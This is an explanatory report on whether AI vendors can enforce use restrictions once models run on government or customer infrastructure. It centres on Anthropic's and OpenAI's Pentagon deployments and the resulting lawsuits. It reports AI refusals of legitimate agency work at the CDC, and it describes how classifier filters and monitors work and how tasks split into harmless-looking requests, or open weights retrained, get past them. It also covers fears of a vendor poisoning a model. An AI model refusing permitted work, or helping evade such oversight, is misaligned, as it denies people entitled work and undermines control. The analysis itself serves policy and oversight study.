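# Whether limits on the use of AI hold once the model runs on a customer's own or government infrastructure

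## How the place where a model runs decides who can enforce its use restrictions

A large language model is a program that answers written requests with text or computer code. The companies that build the strongest models limit what customers may do with them. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both forbid customers to use their models to develop weapons or to monitor people without permission. These limits are called use restrictions, and governments sometimes set them too.

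Most customers reach a model over the internet, and every request passes through software controlled by the vendor (the company that licenses the model). Armed forces, intelligence agencies and some banks and governments want the model to run on a secret network, in a data centre under their own state's control, or on machines in their own building, and vendors increasingly sell it to them that way. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), Amazon's cloud division is bringing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models into customers' own data centres. The contract still restricts how the customer can use the model, but the vendor may no longer be able to see what the customer does with it.

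### What the policies forbid, and for whom

A vendor lists its restrictions in an acceptable use policy. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 survey of 30 developers, defines this as a developer's policy on how people can and cannot use its model. It binds customers because the developer writes it into the terms of service or the model's licence. Klyman distinguishes it from a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model does, for example through training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. The two policies can differ, so a vendor can forbid a use that its model will readily help with.

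Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (November 2026) bars customers from tracking people by their location, communications or associations without their consent, whether live or "through analysis of previously collected data". It also forbids software for a weapon's targeting or fire control. For governments, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) instead bar any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved.

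Government customers can negotiate exceptions to use restrictions. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allows selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence but keeps the bans on weapons design, censorship and domestic surveillance. Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, its independent oversight, the safeguards against misuse and its willingness to maintain a dialogue. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, each for one partner and one use.

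Negotiated terms can differ greatly from the public ones. The US Department of War, as the government has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, used Claude under a policy specific to the department. By January 2026 that policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Klyman had pointed out that under such arrangements the customer knows which uses its contract allows, while regulators and the public may assume that the published policy applies.

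### The steps of enforcement

To enforce a restriction, a vendor must learn that a forbidden use is happening, show that it breaks the terms that customer agreed to, and then stop it or obtain a remedy, such as damages. If any step fails, the restriction has no effect. The published policies are written as if the vendor can do all of this. Anthropic, for example, describes a team that detects and monitors violations, and reserves the right to warn customers and to slow, suspend or end their access.

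It is hard to say how often vendors use these enforcement powers, even on their own services. Klyman reports that, of ten leading developers Stanford researchers examined in 2023, three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two justified enforcement to the users affected.

The customer may see the vendor's power to intervene as a danger. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) makes the military's case that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what a sovereign army is in practice able to decide. An army that accepts this argument will want to run the model where the vendor cannot intervene. So the customers whose uses worry vendors most also have the strongest reason, and often the money, to insist on an arrangement in which the vendor cannot enforce its restrictions itself.

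Vendors and governments have four means of making a restriction hold:

- **Contract.** The parties agree on what the customer may not do and on what follows if it does. A contract reaches any machine anywhere, but it stops nothing until somebody has evidence of a breach.
- **Technical controls.** These are features of the software or hardware that block a use, record it or shut the model down. They work at the moment of use, for as long as the party that runs the machine cannot remove them.
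- **Audit rights.** An audit right lets a vendor or government inspect logs, records or premises to see how a customer uses a product. It can make up for lost sight of the requests, provided that someone keeps honest logs and the customer opens the door.
- **Export law.** A government can require a licence before a company sends chips, software or technology abroad, and can attach conditions on who may use them and for what. A state then does the enforcing, with penalties and the refusal of later licences behind it.

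### Five arrangements

On the vendor's own service, the vendor runs the model and everything around it, including the safety stack, the software that checks requests and answers and can block or report them. OpenAI's *Business terms* allow the company to use customers' content to enforce its policies. Government work also happens on vendor-run services. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that US agencies can use GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT that the federal cloud-security programme has authorised.

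A vendor can also keep its safety systems running inside a government cloud. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which the company runs and updates the filters itself and its security-cleared staff stay involved.

A vendor can lose control of its model after delivering it to a classified network that a third party runs, as Anthropic did at the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or alter or shut down the model after delivery. Cloud providers and the department tested each new version before allowing its use. The court called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

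Another customer may hold a licensed copy on its own premises. Google sells racks of servers that can run air-gapped, or cut off from the internet and so from Google. According to Google, the customer installs the software by downloading it elsewhere and carrying it in on a portable drive. The Google terms for this product keep the company's prohibited-use policy in force, require customers who run the system themselves to install each release within 30 days of notice, and require them to delete all copies when the subscription ends. Google may suspend the use of its models at once if the customer breaches its duty to keep them secure. But Google has no connection to an air-gapped system, so the customer has to carry out the suspension unless the software itself can expire. The package includes filters, but SiliconANGLE (2025) describes them as tools the customer uses to detect harmful content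 and enforce policy.

Finally, some developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey did so with their main models. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, describes an offer that relies on this, in which US agencies take NVIDIA's open models onto isolated machines, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

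| Arrangement | Who sees the requests | Who runs the filters | Who can update the model | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own service | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, at once |
| Government cloud with the vendor's safety stack | Customer, and the vendor's filters and cleared staff | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, by ending the contract |
| Classified network run by a third party | Customer's side; not the vendor | Customer's side | Vendor supplies a new model; operator and customer test and approve it | Customer and operator |
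| Licensed copy on the customer's machines | Customer | Customer, with the vendor's tools | Vendor issues releases; customer installs them | Customer; the vendor only through licence terms or a built-in expiry |
| Freely downloadable weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | Whoever holds the weights | Nobody else |

Some products fit more than one row. Google, for example, also offers to operate its air-gapped system for the customer, so a company that knows the rules is again present where the model runs.

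Trained-in refusal, the model's learned tendency to decline a request, is one safeguard that is present wherever the model runs, because it is part of the weights and needs no outside connection. It is only as reliable as the training that produced it, and anyone who has open weights can remove it with further training.

### Why purpose is harder to police than content

Klyman distinguishes between prohibited content and prohibited end uses. Content restrictions forbid the model to produce certain material for anyone, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or sexual images of children. End-use restrictions forbid certain activities, even if the output a customer uses for them is ordinary. The distinction matters for enforcement because a filter can check the model's output for prohibited content, but a prohibited use depends on what the customer does with the output afterward.

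Anthropic forbids customers to compile dossiers on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", but permits journalism and aggregated analysis that don't serve a forbidden purpose. Two customers could therefore send identical requests and only one of them would break the rule. The sensitivity of the material doesn't reveal much either. ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, warned in its *Commercially Available Information Statement* (2024) that data people think harmless piece by piece can threaten privacy once an agency combines it and analyzes it with modern tools.

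Content rules can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

A vendor with enough context can often work out a customer's purpose. It may know who owns the account, how many people the files cover and what the customer asked for yesterday. A model that works for hours as an agent, opening files and running programs, leaves a much fuller record than a single question does. Klyman notes that looking that closely reduces users' privacy and may lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Only whoever keeps the logs has this context. A model moved onto the customer's machines still refuses to explain nerve agents, but the vendor no longer sees the month of account history that would expose a surveillance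 programme. Purpose limits therefore lose more force than content limits when a model leaves the vendor's service. A limit on mass surveillance of Americans, one of the two uses over which Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, is a purpose limit.

### One request in five places

Suppose an analyst in a defence department has two files of phone location records that the department bought from data brokers. Each row holds a device number, a time and a pair of coordinates. She asks a model to merge the files, match the devices that appear in both and list where each one is at night. She names nobody, and nothing in the request indicates that the phones belong to citizens.

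According to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data*, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, told Congress in January 2021 that it funded another agency's purchases of phone location data. The broker supplied worldwide data without marking which points were in the US. The DIA put the US points in a separate database and required approval from its general counsel, its oversight office and senior leadership before anyone searched it. It had granted permission five times in two and a half years. The DIA held that it needed no warrant, so a contract that allowed any lawful use would, on the agency's reading, allow this one. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, its director would not say yes or no when a senator asked whether the purchases continued.

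Whether the request breaks a rule depends on whose terms apply. Anthropic's public policy requires the phone owners' consent, regardless of their nationality. The restriction in Anthropic's military terms covered mass surveillance of Americans, so there the answer depends on nationality and scale. The Department of War's agreement with OpenAI explicitly mentions commercially acquired data but prohibits only "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons. Coordinates in Ohio would suggest that the owners are Americans but not prove it, since visitors carry phones too. The analyst could also ask only for code to merge the files and run it herself, so the model would never read the coordinates.

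When a model runs on the vendor's own service, the vendor can see which account sent a request. A filter may flag a request involving bulk location data, and an employee can then see that the account belongs to a defence department and check whether the vendor approved the work. If it did not, the vendor can suspend the account that day without having to prove anyone's citizenship. The vendor might miss a contractor whose account looks like an advertising firm's, since such a firm might send much the same request.

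In a government cloud with the vendor's filters, every account belongs to the government, so the vendor learns less from the account. A rule about who may use the service still helps. OpenAI says that the department's intelligence agencies may not use its services without a new agreement, so an analyst at the DIA who used them without one would be in breach whatever her files contained. For an analyst elsewhere in the department, the vendor would have to show that she was tracking Americans and intended to. Its cleared staff can ask her, and the company can end the contract if her answer is unsatisfactory. It is uncertain how much those staff would see, and OpenAI accepts in its principles for national security partnerships that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings.

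When a model runs on a classified network operated by a third party, as Claude does at the Pentagon, a monitor may give a prompt a risk score, but the vendor cannot read the score and the monitor cannot block the request. The model might decline a task that its training leads it to treat as surveillance, but the analyst might then reword the task. The contract still forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but the vendor, which has a reason to enforce that ban, otherwise learns of a violation only if the customer, the operator or a journalist reports it.

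When the department runs a licensed copy on its own machines, it also decides what the filters look for. The Google terms require customers to report any unauthorised use of the software that they become aware of, but a department whose lawyers had approved the search would be unlikely to consider it unauthorised.

When a department runs downloaded weights, nobody outside it sees the request, and if the model refuses, the department's engineers can retrain it until it complies. The licence may restrict use, as Meta's does for its Llama models, but it doesn't let the developer monitor the machine. The only check on the analyst getting the merged file is her own department's procedure, which at the DIA in 2021 required a separate database and three sets of approvals.

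## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a contract limit that the vendor could not monitor

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War went to court over the use of Claude on classified networks run by other companies. The lawsuits produced sworn accounts of what a vendor can do to its model after delivery, information that vendors rarely publish. They also showed how the department reacted when Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions it could not technically enforce.

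### Claude on the defence networks

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, on platforms that Anthropic's partners ran. Defence contractors also built Claude into products and services they sold to the government.

The platform partners were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for this work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A senior Pentagon official likewise described the terms as part of Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor. If a military unit had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic's first complaint would probably have gone to a contractor that depended on the Pentagon for business and had little reason to report its customer.

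For most of this period the department treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Its security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified government work, and in July the department's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the record before the California court, the first discussion of a supply chain risk from Anthropic dates from late February 2026, after the dispute had become public.

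### What Anthropic could do after delivery

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, software that watches requests and can sometimes step in, and the usage policy. Claude Gov kept some of the training. Its live safeguard was reduced to the monitor whose risk scores Anthropic could not read, and the usage policy remained only as a contract term.

The California court found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own. Anthropic cannot patch it the way a software company patches a program. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model and deliver it as a complete replacement. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback and requests.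 The department decides when a new model goes into service.

If Anthropic had learned of a breach, it could have complained to its partner, gone to court or refused to supply the next model. But the copy already on the network would have kept running until the department or the operator switched it off.

The department, for its part, could test Claude's behaviour but could not read the model's weights to find out what Anthropic had trained it to do or refuse. Tests cover only a sample of a model's behaviour, so a refusal might first appear in the middle of an operation. The government's case came to depend largely on this possibility.

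### How the talks broke down

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, required similar wording in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December until 4 March.

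Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It objected to mass surveillance partly for the same reason, since the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. A promise to obey the law does not address that objection. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for instance, considered it lawful to search purchased phone location data without a warrant.

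Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it preferred one. He met Hegseth on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry to meet defence needs, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

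The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as too dangerous to keep and the other as too important to lose. The government could have used the Defense Production Act to override the two contract terms, but it is less clear that it could have used the act to make Anthropic train a model that refuses different requests. The department chose the designation instead, so this was never tested.

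On 26 February Amodei said publicly that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

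The formal papers followed within a week. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying that "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days.

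### Two designations under two laws

The Pentagon relied on two statutes that let officials exclude a supplier of information technology as a supply chain risk. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces covers the military's national security systems. Congress drafted it in 2010 because it was concerned that a globalised computer industry had left those systems open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power over the technology their agencies buy.

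Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but they define the risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 Act covers acts by "any person", and its list of those acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". Challenges under the 2018 Act also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

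Either designation does more than end a contract, because it also bars the supplier from working as a subcontractor. A department that only stops buying Claude can still receive it inside other companies' products. Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a diary of a hearing in the California case, called the section 3252 designation unprecedented. *D.C. Circuit Review*, a digest of that court's work on the legal blog Notice & Comment, contrasted the government's course with simply winding down the relationship.

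### The government's reasons and Anthropic's replies

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the general case for the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argued that a vendor may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a military faces real uncertainty in its operations when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses. This argument does not depend on Anthropic acting in bad faith, and it would apply equally to a vendor with good reasons for its limits.

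The department's official reasons went further. Michael set them out in a four-page memo dated 2 March, while he was still negotiating with Amodei, and expanded on them in two later declarations to the court.

Michael's most serious charge was that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war. In the memo he wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" the model, or alter its behaviour during an operation, if it felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. On 17 March he told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so. Anthropic replied with evidence that it could not reach a deployed model at all. Michael's next declaration, a week later, did not repeat the claim, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

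Their remaining concern was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before handing it over. The California court answered that the department tests every new model and controls when it enters service. The government had offered no evidence that the tests would miss tampering, and did not claim that its audit of the Claude software already in use had found any. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The concern has some basis, because testing alone cannot rule out a well-hidden change, but it applies to every vendor whose models the department uses.

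Michael also objected to how Anthropic proposed to handle exceptions. By his account, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for permission to go beyond a red line. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage policy itself. If Michael's account is right, the offer would have made the two bans more flexible, but it would also have required a commander to get a company employee's approval for an urgent decision, which an army would understandably refuse. Of the arrangements described in the California ruling, only such a call would have let Anthropic know when the department was approaching a forbidden use, and Anthropic would still have depended on the department to make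 the call.

The department's third complaint concerned a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made about Claude's use in a military operation. The executive made it to a company that supplied the department with operational software. Michael took the comment as Anthropic questioning, during active operations, a use that its terms "clearly permitted". The record before the California court does not show what the executive was worried about, and Anthropic took no action to stop the use. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

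The incident shows how few options a vendor has in this arrangement. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it had to ask someone who could if it wanted to know whether a customer was keeping to the contract. The department then cited such a question as evidence that the company could not be trusted.

Finally, the government pointed to tasks that Claude had refused, repeatedly citing the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in its briefs. Anthropic replied that it had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that the commercial model the agency was using follows stricter rules than Claude Gov. The judge found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits malicious or careless, or was unhappy with the solution.

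In his memo, Michael also complained that Anthropic had used the talks for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. This complaint seriously hurt the government in the California case.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department, two to one. The rulings concerned different statutes, but the courts also took different views of the facts that mattered.

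| | Section 3252 designation | 2018 Act designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful; set aside | Lawful; 2–1 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main evidence | Anthropic had no access to deployed models; the memo cited its statements to the press | Restrictions trained into Claude; dispute over a military operation |
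| Free speech | Retaliation for public criticism | Exclusion for refusing a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Required beforehand, and not given | Prompt, with a fair chance to contest |

Judge Lin interpreted the older statute as concerning "covert acts or hacks" and found that a company that openly refuses a contract term has done neither. She also concluded that the security rationale was a pretext, based on the department's conduct, including its threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's friendly email the day after the designation. Since then the government had discussed cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Press reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had started using it.

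The process was also flawed. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the official negotiating the contract, provided it instead. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. One obvious alternative was Anthropic's offer to help the department switch vendors.

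Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements and the Fifth Amendment by denying it the chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The judgment does not require the department to buy Claude or accept the two restrictions, and the department can still end its contracts lawfully. The judgment protects Anthropic from punishment for insisting on the restrictions, but it does not make them easier to enforce.

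On 8 April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the oral argument in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

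In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use posed a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the decision, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Anthropic had admitted that it builds restrictions into the model. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The judges also cited the argument over the military operation, which they said had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

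Michael had written that Anthropic's terms clearly permitted the use in that episode, whereas Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract prohibited it. If the terms were clear, the department's complaint was about Anthropic's attitude, but if they were unclear, the contract was affecting the department's planning even though Anthropic could not enforce it. Lin's account gives little support to either version, since she found no record of what the executive had questioned.

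On free speech, the majority reasoned that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. If such a refusal alone can justify exclusion, saying nothing to the press would not protect a vendor that refuses a term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and evidently read it more narrowly than her colleagues did. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, considers that definition the weakest point in the majority's reasoning. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

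### Trained-in refusals as a ground for exclusion

In its appeals ruling, the D.C. Circuit used an ordinary safety measure as evidence against Anthropic. The court described how Anthropic prevents Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, as well as Claude's constitution, a document of principles that Anthropic uses in training. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, this training makes Claude weigh helpfulness against harm and respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom".

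Those values matter for mass surveillance because a model that has learned to respect privacy might refuse to compile files on thousands of Americans, even if no rule in its training mentions the task. For Anthropic, this was the only safeguard still working on the Pentagon's network, since the company could not block requests and had nobody monitoring them. The department saw the same tendency as a defect because it could not list in advance which lawful tasks the model might refuse.

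There is little evidence that refusals had hampered the military. Lin's ruling describes only one episode, at a civilian health agency using the commercial product, and mentions no case in which Claude Gov declined a surveillance or targeting task. Outside the contract talks, Anthropic said that its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The department also tested each version with the kinds of scenarios it planned to use, so it could have found troublesome refusals before deployment.

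Trained-in refusal might not have enforced the two restrictions, because a surveillance programme can break its work into small requests that look harmless. Claude's refusals at the CDC, which the government cited, were responses to particular prompts, and nothing suggests that Claude had inferred the agency's purpose. The majority could therefore count the refusals against Anthropic without any proof that they protected Americans from surveillance.

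The ruling probably matters to other vendors too. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and no customer can fully predict when a model will do so. Anthropic differed from its competitors because it also rejected the department's contract term. A vendor that accepts "all lawful uses" and then delivers a model that declines a lawful task may face a similar complaint, and the simplest way to avoid one is to train a more compliant model for military customers. Claude Gov already operated under looser rules than the commercial product. The Pentagon could thus end up influencing which requests models are trained to refuse, the part of the safety system that it cannot remove by itself when a model runs on a sealed network.

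### The cost of keeping the restrictions

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. The California court saw the public announcements as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic, presumably to warn other AI companies and defence contractors.

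Lin's temporary order of 26 March limited the damage. When the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts, she replied that this was because of her order. The order did not cover the 2018 Act, however, and contractors took notice when the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

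The size of the penalty is hard to explain, given that Anthropic could not monitor compliance with the two restrictions or switch the model off, as the department's own lawyers came to accept. One explanation is that contract terms influence a customer that takes legal obligations seriously, even when nobody can check. Military lawyers read contracts, and a banned use would have risked a lawsuit or a leak. Hegseth's own explanation was that the military would not let a supplier decide what it could do. On either explanation, the department cared about the written terms, but they influenced it only as long as it was willing to keep Anthropic as a supplier.

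On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues the panel's reading of the 2018 Act gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the California judgment. The two rulings do conflict, though the government could attribute part of the conflict to the difference in wording between the statutes.

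By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force for now, and Lin's judgment does not cover it.

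## OpenAI and the Pentagon: filters run by the vendor on a classified cloud

On 27 February 2026, the day the government cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but it announced limits much like Anthropic's and said it could enforce them. Anthropic had handed its model over and could no longer see how it was used, whereas OpenAI said it would keep running the filters around its model inside the classified cloud, with its own security-cleared staff on hand.

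### The agreement as OpenAI published it

OpenAI announced three red lines the next day. The department may not use the company's models for mass surveillance inside the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically, as a "social credit" system would. Anthropic had not asked for a limit on automated decisions.

Four safeguards are supposed to protect these red lines. The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those in a drone. OpenAI runs and updates the safety stack and will not supply a model without safety training. Cleared engineers work with the government's staff, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The fourth safeguard is the contract, which OpenAI says it could terminate if the department broke it.

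OpenAI released only a few paragraphs of that contract, and critics soon found a gap in them. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the law lets agencies buy Americans' data in bulk from brokers, and that analysing it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to the Pentagon, and on 2 March the company posted two more clauses on surveillance. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the two sides had agreed on the change but not yet signed it. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

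### How a vendor's filter works on a classified network

The main component of such a safety stack is a classifier, a program trained on examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. An analyst's request travels over the classified network to a data centre approved for secret material, where the classifier scores it before the model answers. The classifier can also score attached files, the programs the model runs and the model's answer. The software can block an exchange if a score is very high, or let it through and record an alert if it is only suspicious.

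A cleared employee then opens the alert, reads the surrounding requests and, if the purpose is still unclear, asks the unit what it is doing. If the use is forbidden, the company can complain, suspend the user if it has that power, or end the contract. It can also add the case to the classifier's training examples so the next version detects similar requests.

For vendor-run filters to work, the vendor needs to see the requests, or at least their scores, and needs authority to block a request. Anthropic had neither with Claude Gov. The vendor also needs someone who is allowed to judge the alerts. A security clearance does not give its holder access to every secret programme, so the department can still decide which alerts a cleared OpenAI employee may investigate.

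The number of alerts matters too. If the service handled 200,000 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would receive 200 false alerts a day. A surveillance project that an analyst had split into ordinary-looking database tasks might add only a few real alerts, or none. If the company raised the threshold to save staff time, it would miss more real cases.

OpenAI says it has what it needs, and contract documents released under the Freedom of Information Act partly support this. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), an amendment dated 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work in settings that include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. But their job there is to help government employees install and use the system, which puts them in a poor position to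 report a command for misusing it.

The amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out entirely. It might set out what OpenAI may see and block, or how the department itself supervises the system. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI papers, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the comparison is of little use.

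### What the clauses add to existing law

Most of the published limits repeat rules that already bind the department.

| Published limit | Existing rules | Who could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | The same | Congress, or the department for its own policy, unless the contract fixes today's version |
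| No high-stakes decisions that need human approval under those rules | The same | As above |
| Intelligence work must follow the Constitution, surveillance law, presidential orders and department directives | The same | Congress, the president or the department, with the same proviso |
| No domestic law enforcement beyond what the law permits | The same | Congress, with the same proviso |
| No deliberate tracking of US persons, including with purchased data (March) | No general ban on buying and analysing such data | OpenAI and the department |
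| No use by the department's intelligence agencies (March) | None | OpenAI and the department |
| Cloud deployment only | None | OpenAI and the department |

The weapons clause is much narrower than the red line it is meant to express. The red line rules out directing autonomous weapons at all, while the clause rules out only directing them "independently", and only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that the relevant policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, prohibits neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet that standard by approving a mission in advance, without approving each strike. If the department's lawyers decide a weapon satisfies the directive, it is hard to see what the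 clause would still forbid.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that Hegseth could change this policy on his own. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports that. The sentence on testing weapons cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control gives no date, so the department could read it as meaning whatever policy is in force at the time. The Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use* quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying that the company "intended" lawful use to mean lawful when the contract was signed, but this is evidence of only one party's intent. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would hold the department to a directive that already permits autonomous weapons.

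On surveillance, the February text barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The department could have argued that commercially available location data is not private, or that an internal approval procedure is a constraint. The March text explicitly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Read naturally, it forbids something the law allows, and none of the February clauses on use clearly does that.

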